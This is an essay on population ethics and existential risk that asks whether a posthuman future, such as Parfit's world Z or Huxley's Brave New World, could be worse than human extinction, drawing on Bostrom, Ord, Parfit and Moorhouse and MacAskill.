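# Can a transhumanist future be worse than extinction? Cases of humanity surviving in an unappealing form

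## The question and the terms it needs

Transhumanism is the view that it is possible and desirable to change the human condition radically through technology. Its advocates look forward to much longer lives, sharper minds and more control over mood and character, and some expect people to move from brains into computers. If the changes go far enough, the resulting beings are posthuman, meaning that they descend from humans but have capacities or a way of life far outside the present human range. Much of the writing on humanity's long-term future treats extinction, the end of humanity with no successors, as the most important outcome to avoid. But humanity could also survive for a very long time in a form that people today would find disappointing, alien or repellent, and it is then fair to ask whether survival was better than extinction.

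Here are two possible versions of Earth a thousand years from now. In the first, a pandemic killed the last human centuries ago. Forest covers the cities, animals live there, and nobody remembers that people existed. In the second, ten billion beings are descended from us. They are healthy, live for centuries, and would say, if asked, that they are glad to exist. They have no friends or families, because their ancestors' engineers found that attachment to particular persons caused a lot of grief and removed the capacity for it. They make no music. They spend their days working on a vast shared calculation whose point nobody alive today could understand.

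Someone who recoils from the inhabited Earth could be making any of three claims:

- The future is disappointing. It is better than extinction, but far below the best that humanity could have reached.
- The future is an existential catastrophe. Something has permanently and drastically cut humanity's potential. (Extinction is an existential catastrophe too, so this claim alone does not separate the two Earths.)
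- The future is worse than extinction. If extinction has a value of zero, this future has a value below zero.

People often conflate these, but they need different evidence. Whether a future is an existential catastrophe depends on how permanent and how large the loss is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) observes in *Existential Risks* that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but not an existential catastrophe, since humanity could eventually recover. A fairly comfortable world can be an existential catastrophe if it permanently prevents something far better. This is usually called lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power have become practically permanent.

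A future is worse than extinction only if it contains things that count against it, such as suffering, injustice or (on some theories of population value) lives that are good but not good enough. Losing good things such as friendship, music and understanding can reduce a future's value to zero, the same as extinction, but no lower. The bad must also outweigh the good across the whole future, so a terrible century followed by a million decent years is probably not worse than extinction.

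A world can be a moral catastrophe without being worse than extinction. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) find that today's world is a moral catastrophe according to nearly all the moral outlooks they consider. Most religious views imply that most people follow the wrong faith. Opponents of abortion can point to over 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. They add that these judgments don't commit anyone to thinking that a world that stayed as it is now would be worse than extinction.

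### A scale with extinction at zero

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a way to put numbers on how good a future is. They assign extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which is exceptionally good but not the best anyone could imagine. They value the futures in between by comparing them with gambles. Future X is twice as good as future Y if a 50–50 chance of X or extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain.

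The same idea works for any fraction. To value a future Y, look for the probability p at which a gamble, with chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, would be exactly as good as Y with certainty. Then

v(Y) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

A future at 0.6 is therefore as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. The gamble would be better than that future at 70–30 odds and worse at 50–50. Moorhouse and MacAskill call any future above 0.5 "mostly great". A future at 0.6 lacks two-fifths of what humanity could have had, which is a lot, but few people would call it a drastic curtailment.

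A guaranteed future worth 0.01 is worse than a gamble with a 2 per cent chance of the best future and a 98 per cent chance of extinction. If the loss is permanent, this is an existential catastrophe on most readings, and it comes close to the definition in *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026), a near-total loss of value. But a value of 0.01 does not mean that life there is bleak. Moorhouse warned against this reading in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a public question-and-answer session. He said that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one can sound hollow, yet its joy, freedom and discovery would be entirely real and could dwarf all the good that humanity has enjoyed so far. The number is tiny because it is measured against a best future that may be enormously good. Awkwardly, a world much happier than ours could therefore count as an existential catastrophe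 by definition.

A future at −0.1 needs a different gamble. No mixture of the best future and extinction can be as bad as this one, since extinction for certain is already better. So the bad future has to go into the lottery and extinction has to be the sure thing. If q is the chance of the best feasible future, and the bad future comes about otherwise, the two options are equally good when

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−0.1) = 0,

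which gives q = 1/11. One chance in eleven of the best future would just make up for ten chances in eleven of the bad one. At −1 the chances would have to be even. The point about the yardstick holds on this side as well, and it is less comforting: if the best feasible future spans galaxies, then −0.1 could stand for more misery than the whole of history contains.

A future's value on this scale depends partly on attitudes to risk, because the scale uses a gamble. Suppose two people agree about how good every life is in Y and in the best feasible future. One dreads losing everything and would not give up Y for less than an 80 per cent chance of the best future, while the other would accept 60 per cent. The first then values Y at 0.8 and the second at 0.6. Moorhouse and MacAskill also concede that some reasonable moral views do not allow numbers of this kind, though they think a wide variety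 do, including views that do not judge actions by their consequences alone. The zero point also depends somewhat on when extinction happens. The paper refers to near-term extinction, but the summary by Forethought, the research organisation that published it, refers to extinction in a few hundred years, which leaves room for several more centuries of human life.

The value of extinction isn't exactly zero either. In the example, animals still live on Earth after humans are gone, and their lives may be good or bad. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. Human extinction would end that suffering, but wild animals would live on. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or a civilisation from elsewhere might one day use the stars that humans would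 have settled. How humanity ends also matters, because eight billion violent deaths would be horrific in a way that a slow decline through freely chosen childlessness would not.

The zero is best read as the value of the world if humanity ended, however good or bad that world would be. Other futures are scored by how much better or worse they are than that. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean a world has no value, just as 0°C doesn't mean an absence of heat. If nature without people holds a great deal of suffering, a rather grim posthuman civilisation that relieved it could score above extinction even though nobody would call that civilisation good.

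### Bostrom's and Ord's kinds of failure

Bostrom's 2002 paper was an early attempt to sort the ways in which humanity could lose its future without dying out. He borrowed the names of his four classes partly from T. S. Eliot:

- Bangs: Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, by accident or on purpose.
- Crunches: human life goes on in some form, but humanity permanently loses its chance of becoming posthuman.
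- Shrieks: humanity, or part of it, does become posthuman, but what it attains is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then develops, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree.

One of Bostrom's shrieks begins with a person who copies their mind into a computer and makes the copy more intelligent, which makes it better at improving itself further. If the improvements build on each other quickly enough, a single mind could gain the power to shape the whole posthuman world to its own preferences. Bostrom says in a parenthesis that in the worst case such a world "would be worse than worthless", but he does not say how likely that case is. Most shrieks, as he describes them, are worlds that contain only a small part of the good they could have contained, so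 they would still have positive value.

Bostrom's main whimper results from competition. Minds that run on computers can copy themselves almost at once, so selection among them could be very fast. Minds that spend resources on what he calls hobbies, such as play or art, have less left for growth than minds that don't. Unless property rights are almost perfectly secure, or some authority intervenes in their favour, the hobbyists dwindle and may die out. Bostrom notes that the most competitive activities might not involve any consciousness.

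Each of these classes contains a judgement about value, as Bostrom acknowledges. He writes that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In his example, if a large part of what is desirable is that the people now alive get to become posthuman themselves, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now is a shriek, because nearly all of them will be dead. He leaves that problem unsolved. He also says that the class of bangs assumes that being alive is not worse than not being alive. Schopenhauer would have denied this, and if Schopenhauer was right, human extinction is no disaster in the relevant sense.

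Of Bostrom's categories, crunches give a critic of transhumanism the most to object to. If people much like us lived decent lives on Earth for a hundred million years and never became anything else, that would be a crunch, and so an existential disaster, on Bostrom's definition. Someone who thinks the human condition is worth keeping would see no disaster in it. Bostrom measures failure against the posthuman future that humanity might have had, and a person who does not want that future has no reason to accept that standard.

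Bostrom revised the scheme in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new version classifies outcomes by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly have. Humanity can go extinct before that point, stagnate permanently short of it, reach it with good prospects and then ruin them, or reach it in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. Bostrom calls this last outcome flawed realisation. It covers most of the outcomes he had earlier called shrieks, and most of the posthuman futures that people find repellent belong there if they belong anywhere in the scheme. The revision does little to meet the critic's objection, since the hundred million years of ordinary human life now count as permanent stagnation.

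The philosopher Toby Ord sorts futures by what becomes permanent. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists three possibilities: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". "Terrible" suggests a place where people would be better off dead, whereas "little or no value" suggests one whose value is zero or slightly above. Ord's category covers both, so calling a future an unrecoverable dystopia does not settle whether it is worse than extinction.

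Ord then divides dystopias by who wants them. The entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives an example of each kind. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants it. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates this, but none can safely be the first to stop. In a desired dystopia, most people want things as they are. The example, from Bostrom, is a rich and intricate civilisation that has handed over all its work and thought to computer minds. Its inhabitants may insist that they are conscious and that their lives are worth living, but in fact none of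 them is conscious.

These examples fall at different points on the scale. The shock society plausibly lies below zero, depending on how good the other sixteen hours are. The unconscious civilisation lies at or very near zero on any theory that ties value to the welfare of conscious beings, so it is no better or worse than the empty Earth. As the EA Forum entry points out, someone who gives priority to preventing suffering may not see it as a catastrophe. The same entry mentions a world in which everyone lives as well as the most privileged citizens of the richest countries do today. That world would be far above zero, but a classical utilitarian could count it as a dystopia if it were permanent, because so much more happiness was possible. "Dystopia" therefore covers positive, zero and negative futures, and we cannot tell which kind a future is from knowing who wants the system.

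### When the species ends but something carries on

All of this assumes that we can tell survival from extinction, which is not so clear with posthumans. The philosopher Émile Torres (2023) counts at least six distinct types of human extinction. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and for good, and final extinction happens when it also leaves no successors. The difference matters to someone like the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who hoped in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that machines would replace us. On Torres's reading, Moravec would regard the end of *Homo sapiens* as very good if the machines succeeded us, but as a great tragedy if nothing did.

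Torres also allows for an intermediate case, in which humanity has successors but they lack something essential, such as consciousness or a moral sense. By the definition of extinction given at the start, humanity has not gone extinct, because it has successors. But someone who cares about the missing attribute may feel that humanity has gone extinct in every way that matters. Two people could agree on every fact about the ten billion calculating beings and still disagree over whether humanity survived, because one thinks a successor must be able to love particular people and the other does not.

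Bostrom's 2002 wording makes the difficulty worse. He defines his subject by the fate of Earth-originating intelligent life, and a thinking machine built on Earth seems to qualify, unless one denies that it is alive. Yet he lists the machine that annihilates humankind under bangs, the class in which such life goes extinct. A superintelligence with faulty goals also appears among the shrieks. Perhaps he assumed that such a machine has nothing in it worth counting, but that judgement about what successors must be like needs its own argument.

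Whether we call our successors "human" matters little to whether their future is worse than extinction. If they lack whatever makes a life valuable, their world is worth about as much as an empty one. It is worth less only if it also contains something bad, such as pain.

### By whose standards

The two obvious standpoints from which to judge the ten billion are ours and that of the beings who will live there. From our standpoint they have lost friendship and music, though from their own they lack nothing.

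In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes two camps that divide along a similar line. The first holds what he calls a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must be recognisably human in its values. On this view, a future run by AI successors might be empty of what we care about, even if it involved a lot of moral reflection and nothing that would offend us. The second camp, which includes Dan Faggella with his idea of a "Worthy Successor", thinks a great future must differ radically from humanity today, in its values and perhaps in the kind of beings who live in it. Both camps want to avoid an obvious disaster from AI, but they could disagree profoundly about what should come afterwards.

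The inhabitants' standpoint has an obvious claim to authority because the lives in question are theirs. How much authority it has depends on what makes a life go well, and Moorhouse and MacAskill set out the three main accounts. On hedonism, only conscious experience matters, so if the ten billion feel as glad as they say, their lives are good. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, their lives are also good, provided they want what they have. On an objective list view, knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty are good for people whether or not they want them, and the ten billion are badly off without knowing it. In ordinary life today, mostly the same things are good for people on all three accounts, but that stops being true once engineers can decide what a being will feel and want.

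If someone designed the inhabitants to approve of their world, their testimony is weak evidence that it is good. In the civilisation of unconscious machines, such testimony is no evidence at all, because the machines experience nothing.

But our own standpoint is not obviously more reliable. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the agricultural revolution most people have lived amid slavery, the subjugation of women and other grave wrongs, and that often the wrongness was not obvious at the time, even to the victims. People can therefore be badly mistaken about the world they live in, which weakens the testimony of the ten billion. The same history gives us some reason to expect that a few of our own firm convictions are mistaken too, perhaps including some we would use to condemn them. A theory of value may agree with neither them nor us. Someone who says that a future is worse than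 extinction may mean that the people in it would rather not exist, or that we would rather they did not.

### A ranking is not a recommendation

Calling a future "worse than extinction" compares two outcomes but does not by itself settle what anyone should do. Moorhouse draws a related distinction in the thread between the action with the highest expected value and the right action. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, usually treat these as the same, but many other people do not. They can rank an outcome very low and still hold that some ways of avoiding it, above all mass killing, are forbidden.

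Even for a consequentialist, ranking one future against extinction says little about what to do, because nobody gets to choose either one for certain. Suppose that survival carries a 5 per cent chance of a future at −0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of one at 0.1. The expected value of survival is then 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is well above zero. There are also more than two options. Someone who is sure that the shock society would be worse than an empty Earth can spend a career making that society less likely, or making sure that people living in it could get out.

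## Parfit's world of muzak and potatoes: vast numbers of barely good lives

The shock society would fall below zero because of the pain in it. It is harder to see how a painless future could be worse than extinction. The standard test case comes from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. He imagined a world, Z, with an enormous population whose lives are only just worth living. Nobody in Z suffers, but there is little happiness either, and "all they have is muzak and potatoes". (Muzak is bland background music of the kind that shops and lifts used to play.)

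Parfit built Z to test the total view, the theory that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. He compared Z with A, a world of ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life. However happy the people in A are, a large enough Z contains more total welfare, just as enough bottles with one drop of milk in each hold more milk than a few full ones. So on the total view Z is better than A. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people want to reject it.

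Rejecting it leaves the question about extinction open. Someone can think Z far worse than A and still think Z better than nothing.

Parfit granted that nobody will ever face a choice between A and Z, because resources are limited and it takes a lot of them just to make a life worth living. He didn't think that made the total view acceptable. If a principle gives a terrible answer in a case we can clearly imagine, that counts against it whether or not the case can arise. (Software minds that need few resources, a later case, might make Z less far-fetched.)

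In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) admitted that his first description of Z was too simple. If people like us had nothing but muzak and potatoes, some would compose long poems in their heads and live fairly well, as some political prisoners have done in solitary confinement. Others would find such a life worse than nothing. So he asked readers to suppose that Z's inhabitants are psychologically much simpler than we are. If they are also our descendants, Z is a posthuman future.

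Lives in Z are literally worth living, but only barely. If the neutral level, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, is 0, lives in Z are at about +1. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks privileged people today live at roughly this level. *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion* reconstructs his argument that if our lives are no different from lives in Z, the Repugnant Conclusion isn't repugnant. If he is right about our lives, anyone who ranks Z below extinction should worry about the present world too.

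### Adding up the lives

Suppose world Z contains a trillion people, each with a welfare of +1. On the total view, they add 1 trillion to the value of the world and extinction adds nothing, so Z is better than extinction. Ten billion people at +100 would also add 1 trillion. If Z contained two trillion drab lives instead of one trillion, the total view would rank it above the world of ten billion, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

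On a critical-level theory, a new life must exceed some fixed level of welfare, c, for its existence to make the world better. The value of a population is then

V = sum of (welfare − c) = number of lives × (average welfare − c),

which is the form given by Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (an axiology is a theory of what makes one outcome better than another). With c = 2, each life in Z scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the trillion together score −1 trillion. Z is now worse than extinction, and doubling its population makes it twice as bad. The ten billion people at +100 score 98 each, or +0.98 trillion, so the theory also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

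Z counts as bad only if the critical level is higher than the level at which people in Z live. At c = 0.5, for example, the trillion lives would score +0.5 trillion. Defenders of a critical level need a reason to set it high enough. Their main motive is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, though a weaker version of it survives, since a big enough population at 2.01 still ranks above the ten billion. Parfit thought this version much easier to accept if lives at the critical level are, as the philosopher John Broome supposes, reasonably good.

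The most direct argument against a critical level starts from what Parfit called mere addition. His example is the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. One group lives in Europe, Asia and Africa, and another, less well off but with lives well worth living, lives in the Americas. Neither knows that the other exists. Parfit found it hard to believe that the world would have been better if the Americas had been empty, and asked of the extra people, "Why are they such a blot on the Universe?" He contrasted them with a group of innocent people in a kind of hell, who would all kill themselves if their torturers let them. Everyone, including the people in that group, agrees that the world would be better without their lives.

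The extra people in Parfit's Americas are better off than anyone in Z, and their lives might well be above a critical level of 2. But his question also applies to the people in Z. Their existence is bad for nobody, and unlike the people in hell, they have no reason to wish they had never existed.

### A billion lives in torment

The main objection to critical levels is that they can imply it would be better for the future to contain a billion people in torment than the trillion people in Z, who have nothing wrong in their lives. Suppose the billion people are all at −100. With c = 2, each scores −102, so together they score −102 billion, or about −0.1 trillion. Z scored lower, at −1 trillion.

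Even if the torment were worse, a large enough Z would rank below it. Ten billion people at −1,000 score about −10 trillion, and eleven trillion people in Z would score lower. Tarsney and Thomas call the general result the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, which says that for any population of entirely bad lives, some population of entirely good lives ranks below it. Every theory of this additive kind with a positive critical level implies this conclusion.

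The word "sadistic" comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Parfit thought it unfair, because people who hold the theory don't want anyone to be tortured and would regret the existence of the tormented billion. He seems right about these people, but their attitudes don't make the theory's ranking more plausible, and Parfit himself said he could not see how the view could be true.

A better reply for defenders of critical levels is that every theory in this area has some awful implication. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that any theory that ranks outcomes by welfare alone and meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counter-intuitive conclusions. *Revisiting variable value population principles* adds that, given a fairly mild assumption, any principle that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion.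 *In Defence of Repugnance* argues that we should instead accept the Repugnant Conclusion and give up the intuition against it, because the theories devised to avoid it have consequences that are even harder to believe.

Those who want to rank Z below A may find these implications worth accepting. This reasoning gives less support to ranking Z below extinction, because people can, as Parfit eventually did, reject the Repugnant Conclusion without ranking Z that low.

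A defender could also keep Z below zero and deny that any number of drab lives is as bad as torment. Badness would then come in two grades, and no amount of the milder grade would be as bad as the graver one. Tarsney and Thomas note that theories with such grades can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. But the defender must give up an assumption that many find appealing, that enough of a smaller good or evil always outweighs a larger one. The defender also has to say where torment starts. Lives can get worse by tiny steps from −1 to −100, and it would be odd for one of those steps to make an unlimited difference.

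### If good lives add nothing

One version of the critical-level theory counts lives between 0 and 2 as neither good nor bad for the world. It makes the tormented billion worse than Z, as it should, but it gives Z a value of zero, the same as extinction. It also implies what Parfit called the Callous Conclusion, that if people's lives were going to fall just short of reasonably good, it would be no worse if those lives were barely worth living instead.

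Some people would go further and say that adding good lives is neutral, however good they are. On this view, we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create new people just because they would be happy, so neither Z nor a paradise is better than extinction.

Neutrality can't mean that such a future is exactly as good as extinction. Suppose that the trillion people could live at +1 or at +2. If both futures were exactly as good as extinction, they would be exactly as good as each other. But the future at +2 is better for everyone in it. Someone who thinks good lives are neutral therefore needs a looser relation, such as the one Parfit describes. Two things are imprecisely equally good when neither is better, and a slight improvement to one would not make it better than the other. Being a doctor might be no better and no worse for you than being either a fairly successful writer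 or a slightly more successful one, although you would rather be the more successful writer. Z at +1 and Z at +2 could both stand in this relation to extinction.

Most people who think good lives are neutral still think that miserable lives make the world worse. On this view, a future with a trillion people at +100 and one person at −1 would have a negative total, because the good lives would add nothing to offset the bad one. Real futures would therefore nearly always be worse than extinction. Z is an exception because Parfit stipulated that nothing in it is bad. Even a negative utilitarian, who thinks that only the relief or prevention of suffering matters, would not consider Z worse than extinction, since neither involves any suffering.

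### Averages, and who is in them

On the average view, one outcome is better than another if the lives in it go better on average. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose that their lives averaged +10. If humanity ends now, the average stays at 10. If Z comes next, the average over all of history is

(100 billion × 10 + 1,000 billion × 1) ÷ 1,100 billion ≈ 1.8,

so Z is worse than extinction.

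The calculation has to include people who have already died. If only future people counted, extinction would leave nobody to average over, and the average view doesn't rank worlds with nobody in them. The average also can't be limited to the people alive at a given time, because then, as Parfit pointed out, the world would improve if everyone but the best-off died.

On the average view, Z is worse than extinction only because our ancestors' lives were better. If they had averaged 0.5, Z would have raised the average and been better than extinction. With ancestors at 10, even a splendid future in which everyone lives at +9 is worse than extinction. Parfit observed that the average view could imply that it would be best if only Norwegians had children from now on. The view also shares the critical-level theory's problem with torment. Adding the billion people at −100 to our history lowers the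 average to 8.9, while adding Z lowers it to 1.8, so the view ranks the torment as much better than Z.

This resemblance is no accident. Suppose that N people have lived, with average welfare c, and that n more are added at welfare w. The average changes by

n × (w − c) ÷ (N + n).

The change is positive if w is above c and negative if it is below. So when comparing a future with extinction, the average view always gives the same answer as a critical-level theory whose critical level is the average so far. The two can disagree about futures of different sizes, because n is also in the denominator, so each additional person changes the average by less. But if N is far larger than n, this effect is small, and the change is close to n × (w − c) ÷ N, which is the critical-level score divided by a constant.

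Tarsney and Thomas prove this for any pair of populations. They call the lives that exist whichever option comes about the background population. If it is large enough, the average view ranks the options as the matching critical-level theory does, whenever that theory ranks one above the other. By their formula, the average view still ranks Z above the tormented billion if there are 10 billion past lives at +10. Above roughly 11 billion, it ranks the tormented billion higher, in agreement with a critical level of 10. The number of humans who have actually lived is well over that threshold. Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for variable value views, on which each extra good life adds less than the one before.

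So the average view ranks Z below extinction only if the background average is above +1. But humans are a small part of the background. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively assume that 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any given time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them have died each year. That comes to 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals, several million for every human who has ever lived. Most were small and many died young, so their average welfare was probably near zero and may have been slightly negative.

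If we put the mammals at zero and keep the 100 billion humans at +10, the average life so far is worth about 0.0000015. Adding Z doubles that to about 0.000003, so the average view now ranks Z above extinction. Against this background, the average view also implies that adding two trillion people at +1 is better than adding ten billion at +100. This brings back a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, which Tarsney and Thomas call Repugnant Addition.

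Someone who likes the average view because it condemns Z will want to exclude the animals from the calculation. Perhaps a mouse should count for less than a person. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested one-fiftieth, but that would still leave the equivalent of about 10^16 lives. If we weight mammals by lifespan and by the number of neurons in the cortex, about 10^13 remain, and the average would be near 0.1, well below the +1 in Z. To keep the average above 1, each mammal would have to count for less than about 1.5 millionths of a human.

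Another response is to count only lives that our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that people at different times who all followed such a rule could work against each other. The rule also wouldn't help much with Z, because wild animals will go on living if humanity dies out, and if their lives average around zero, adding Z would raise the average.

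The universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part that we could ever reach, so if alien civilisations are common, nearly all of them belong to the background population that we cannot affect. Nobody knows how they are doing. If they are flourishing, average welfare could be so high that even an excellent human future would lower it, and so would be worse than extinction on the average view. People's objection to Z, the world of muzak and potatoes, does not depend on how well aliens live, so the average view is a poor way to express it.

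### Losing Mozart

This world may bother people because everything most worth having has gone from it. Parfit made an analogous point about a single life. He imagined choosing between a Century of Ecstasy, with an extremely high quality of life, and a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes, in which every day is just worth living. If value simply adds up, the eternity must eventually be better. Parfit would choose the century, and he thought no number of drab days could be as good for him.

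Parfit then applied the idea to whole worlds. In Z, people's lives are barely worth living and the best things in life have disappeared. To separate these two features, he supposed that everyone in Z has one of the best experiences, or takes part in one of the best activities, one time in their life, and has only muzak and potatoes the rest of the time. He still found it hard to believe that this Z is better than A, but he found that conclusion less repugnant. So part of the objection to Z must come from the loss of the best things. He also imagined a long series of changes leading to Z. Mozart's music is lost in one change, Haydn's in the next, then Venice, then Verona. Each change brings a large net benefit to the people it affects. On the view he called perfectionism, such a change can still be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life.

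Parfit was uncomfortable with perfectionism and wrote that it seemed to him "at times, crazy". Music ranges fairly smoothly from Mozart to muzak. If each kind is only slightly better than the next, it is hard to see how the best could be worth more than any amount of music that is nearly as good.

By 2016 Parfit thought he could answer this with imprecision. Neighbouring worlds in the series differ in quality and in numbers, and neither needs to be better than the other. But "not better than" doesn't carry over from step to step. The more successful writer's life is no better than the doctor's, and the doctor's is no better than the less successful writer's, yet the more successful writer's life is plainly better than the less successful one's. In the same way, A can be better than Z even if no single step in the long series between them makes things better or worse. Parfit conceded that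 denying an improvement at some of the steps was implausible on its own, but he thought it less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

The resulting view ranks Z below A however many people live in Z. But Parfit also held that every life worth living is good in itself, and that the value of such lives never diminishes as their number grows. Suppose we give each world two scores, the first for high-quality lives and the second for drab ones, and use the second only to break ties. World A gets (1 trillion, 0), Z gets (0, 1 trillion) and extinction gets (0, 0). Z has a lower first score than A, so it ranks below A, but it ties with extinction on that score and beats it on the second. Parfit's own view is less precise than these numbers, but it gives the same order. The loss of Mozart can't make Z worse than extinction, because extinction involves the same loss.

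This view also leaves Z without a value on the scale that puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, if we extend the pairs to gambles in the simplest way. A gamble between A and extinction is then better than Z for certain, however small the chance of A, as long as it is above zero. Z's value must therefore be lower than every positive number, but it must also be above 0, because Z is better than extinction. A perfectionist can regard Z as an existential catastrophe that is almost as bad as extinction but still preferable to it.

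### What it takes to rank Z below nothing

Anyone who calls Z worse than extinction has to accept that a person's existence can make the world worse even if nothing in that person's life is bad, the life is good for them, and nobody else is harmed. This claim is coherent, and a critical level above +1 expresses it, but it also applies to lives outside Z. If most people before modern medicine lived at about +1, then a critical level of 2 implies that their existence made the world worse, and that their happiness only made it less bad than it might have been. The same view implies that a planet of lizards basking contentedly in the sun would be worse than bare rock.

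A defender might set a lower critical level for lizards than for people. But Parfit came to describe the inhabitants of Z as much simpler than we are, so they may deserve a lower level too. If that level is low enough, Z is again better than extinction.

Another way to condemn Z is to deny that its people have lives worth living. Someone with an objective list view might say that a life without friendship, knowledge or beauty is bad for the person who lives it, however pleasant it feels. Then even the total view, which has no critical level, ranks Z below extinction. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) mentions a more extreme version, on which no life has positive welfare. But a footnote in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* points out that moving the neutral level does not remove the problem. If lives of muzak and potatoes fall below that level, we can imagine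 lives just above it, with slightly better music and one good friend each, and ask whether a trillion of them would be worse than none.

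## Brave New World: people engineered to be content

Unlike the people in Parfit's Z, who have very little of anything, including pleasure, the people in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) have a great deal of pleasure but not much else. They are healthy, busy and cheerful, and nearly all of them like the world they live in, yet most readers find it horrible. Few of them suffer and hardly any would change places with us, so if this future is worse than extinction, it must be mainly because of what its people have become.

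### How the World State makes its citizens

*Brave New World* is set around 2540, when ten World Controllers govern two billion people. In the opening chapter, an official shows students round a hatchery, where technicians grow embryos in bottles and sort them into five castes, from Alphas at the top to Epsilons at the bottom. The technicians make each egg for the three lower castes divide into up to ninety-six identical twins. They also give lower-caste embryos less oxygen, which stunts the brain first and then the skeleton, and the official's colleague explains that this is acceptable because Epsilons don't need human intelligence.

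The State then conditions people to like a fate they can't escape. Embryos bound for work in the tropics learn to dread cold. Nurses give Delta babies electric shocks when they reach for books and flowers, so that they will hate both for life. While Beta children sleep, a voice under the pillow tells them how glad they are to be Betas. The message is repeated 120 times each session, three times a week, for thirty months, or about 47,000 times in all.

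Adults work about seven and a half hours a day. They have sport, many sexual partners, and the "feelies", films whose sensations the audience can feel. A drug called soma relieves bad moods. They stay youthful almost until death and don't fear dying. They have no parents, spouses or children, and when a young woman sees only one man for four months, her friend scolds her. The State locks away Shakespeare and the Bible and limits scientists to approved work. It sends the few people who are too curious or too individual for this life to islands, where they can live among others like themselves. One of them is Helmholtz Watson, a propaganda writer who wants to write something better. He asks for an island with a bad climate because he thinks storms would help him write.

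### The Savage's argument with Mustapha Mond

John, whom everyone calls the Savage, grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with a volume of Shakespeare. Near the end of the novel he argues with Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe. Mond's case, as Huxley presents it, comes to roughly this:

1. People who feel strongly are unstable, and unstable people can't run the machines that keep two billion others alive.
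2. Tragedy, free science, heroism, religion and love for particular people all depend on strong feelings or on the freedom to upset things.
3. So a society has to choose between these goods and stability.
4. Stability, and the happiness it makes possible, are worth more.

Mond accepts that what his society gave up has value. When the Savage says that *Othello* is better than the feelies, Mond agrees at once. He was a talented physicist who had to choose between research on an island and a career in government, and he sometimes regrets giving up science.

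The third step is weak. The Savage asks why the State doesn't make everybody an Alpha, since it can get whatever it likes out of its bottles. Mond replies that the Controllers once settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to run the island. Nobody would do the dull jobs. Within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of them, and the survivors asked the Controllers to come back. But the State had bred and conditioned those Alphas for Alpha work, so the experiment is weak evidence about people in general. Mond also admits that the State has thousands of unused plans for saving labour. It doesn't use them because when it gave Ireland a four-hour working day, the Irish became restless and took more soma. But the State had raised these people too, and hadn't raised them to do anything with free time.

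Huxley can impose this bargain in his novel, but he gives little reason to think a real society would face it. He later saw this as a fault, writing in a 1946 foreword that the book's most serious defect was offering the Savage only two options, an insane utopia and a primitive village.

The dispute about value is harder to settle. The Savage asks whether a man who lounges in front of the feelies, chewing sex-hormone gum, hasn't been degraded by his pleasures. "Degrade him from what position?" asks Mond. He argues that the man is a perfect citizen by the State's standards, and that you can't judge one game by the rules of another. The Savage quotes *Troilus and Cressida* to argue that a thing's value doesn't depend only on what somebody wants. The Savage has the stronger argument, because Mond has already judged *Othello* by a standard that his citizens don't share.

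Mond then tells the Savage that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to cancer, hunger, typhoid and torture. The Savage claims them all, but he didn't need to, since someone can want poetry and freedom without wanting the suffering Mond lists.

### What the experience machine isolates

A hedonist would find little to object to in this world, where people may enjoy their lives more than most people do today. Someone who equates wellbeing with getting what one wants should also approve, since Mond's citizens never want what they can't get. On an objective list view, these lives do well on pleasure but badly on knowledge, achievement and love.

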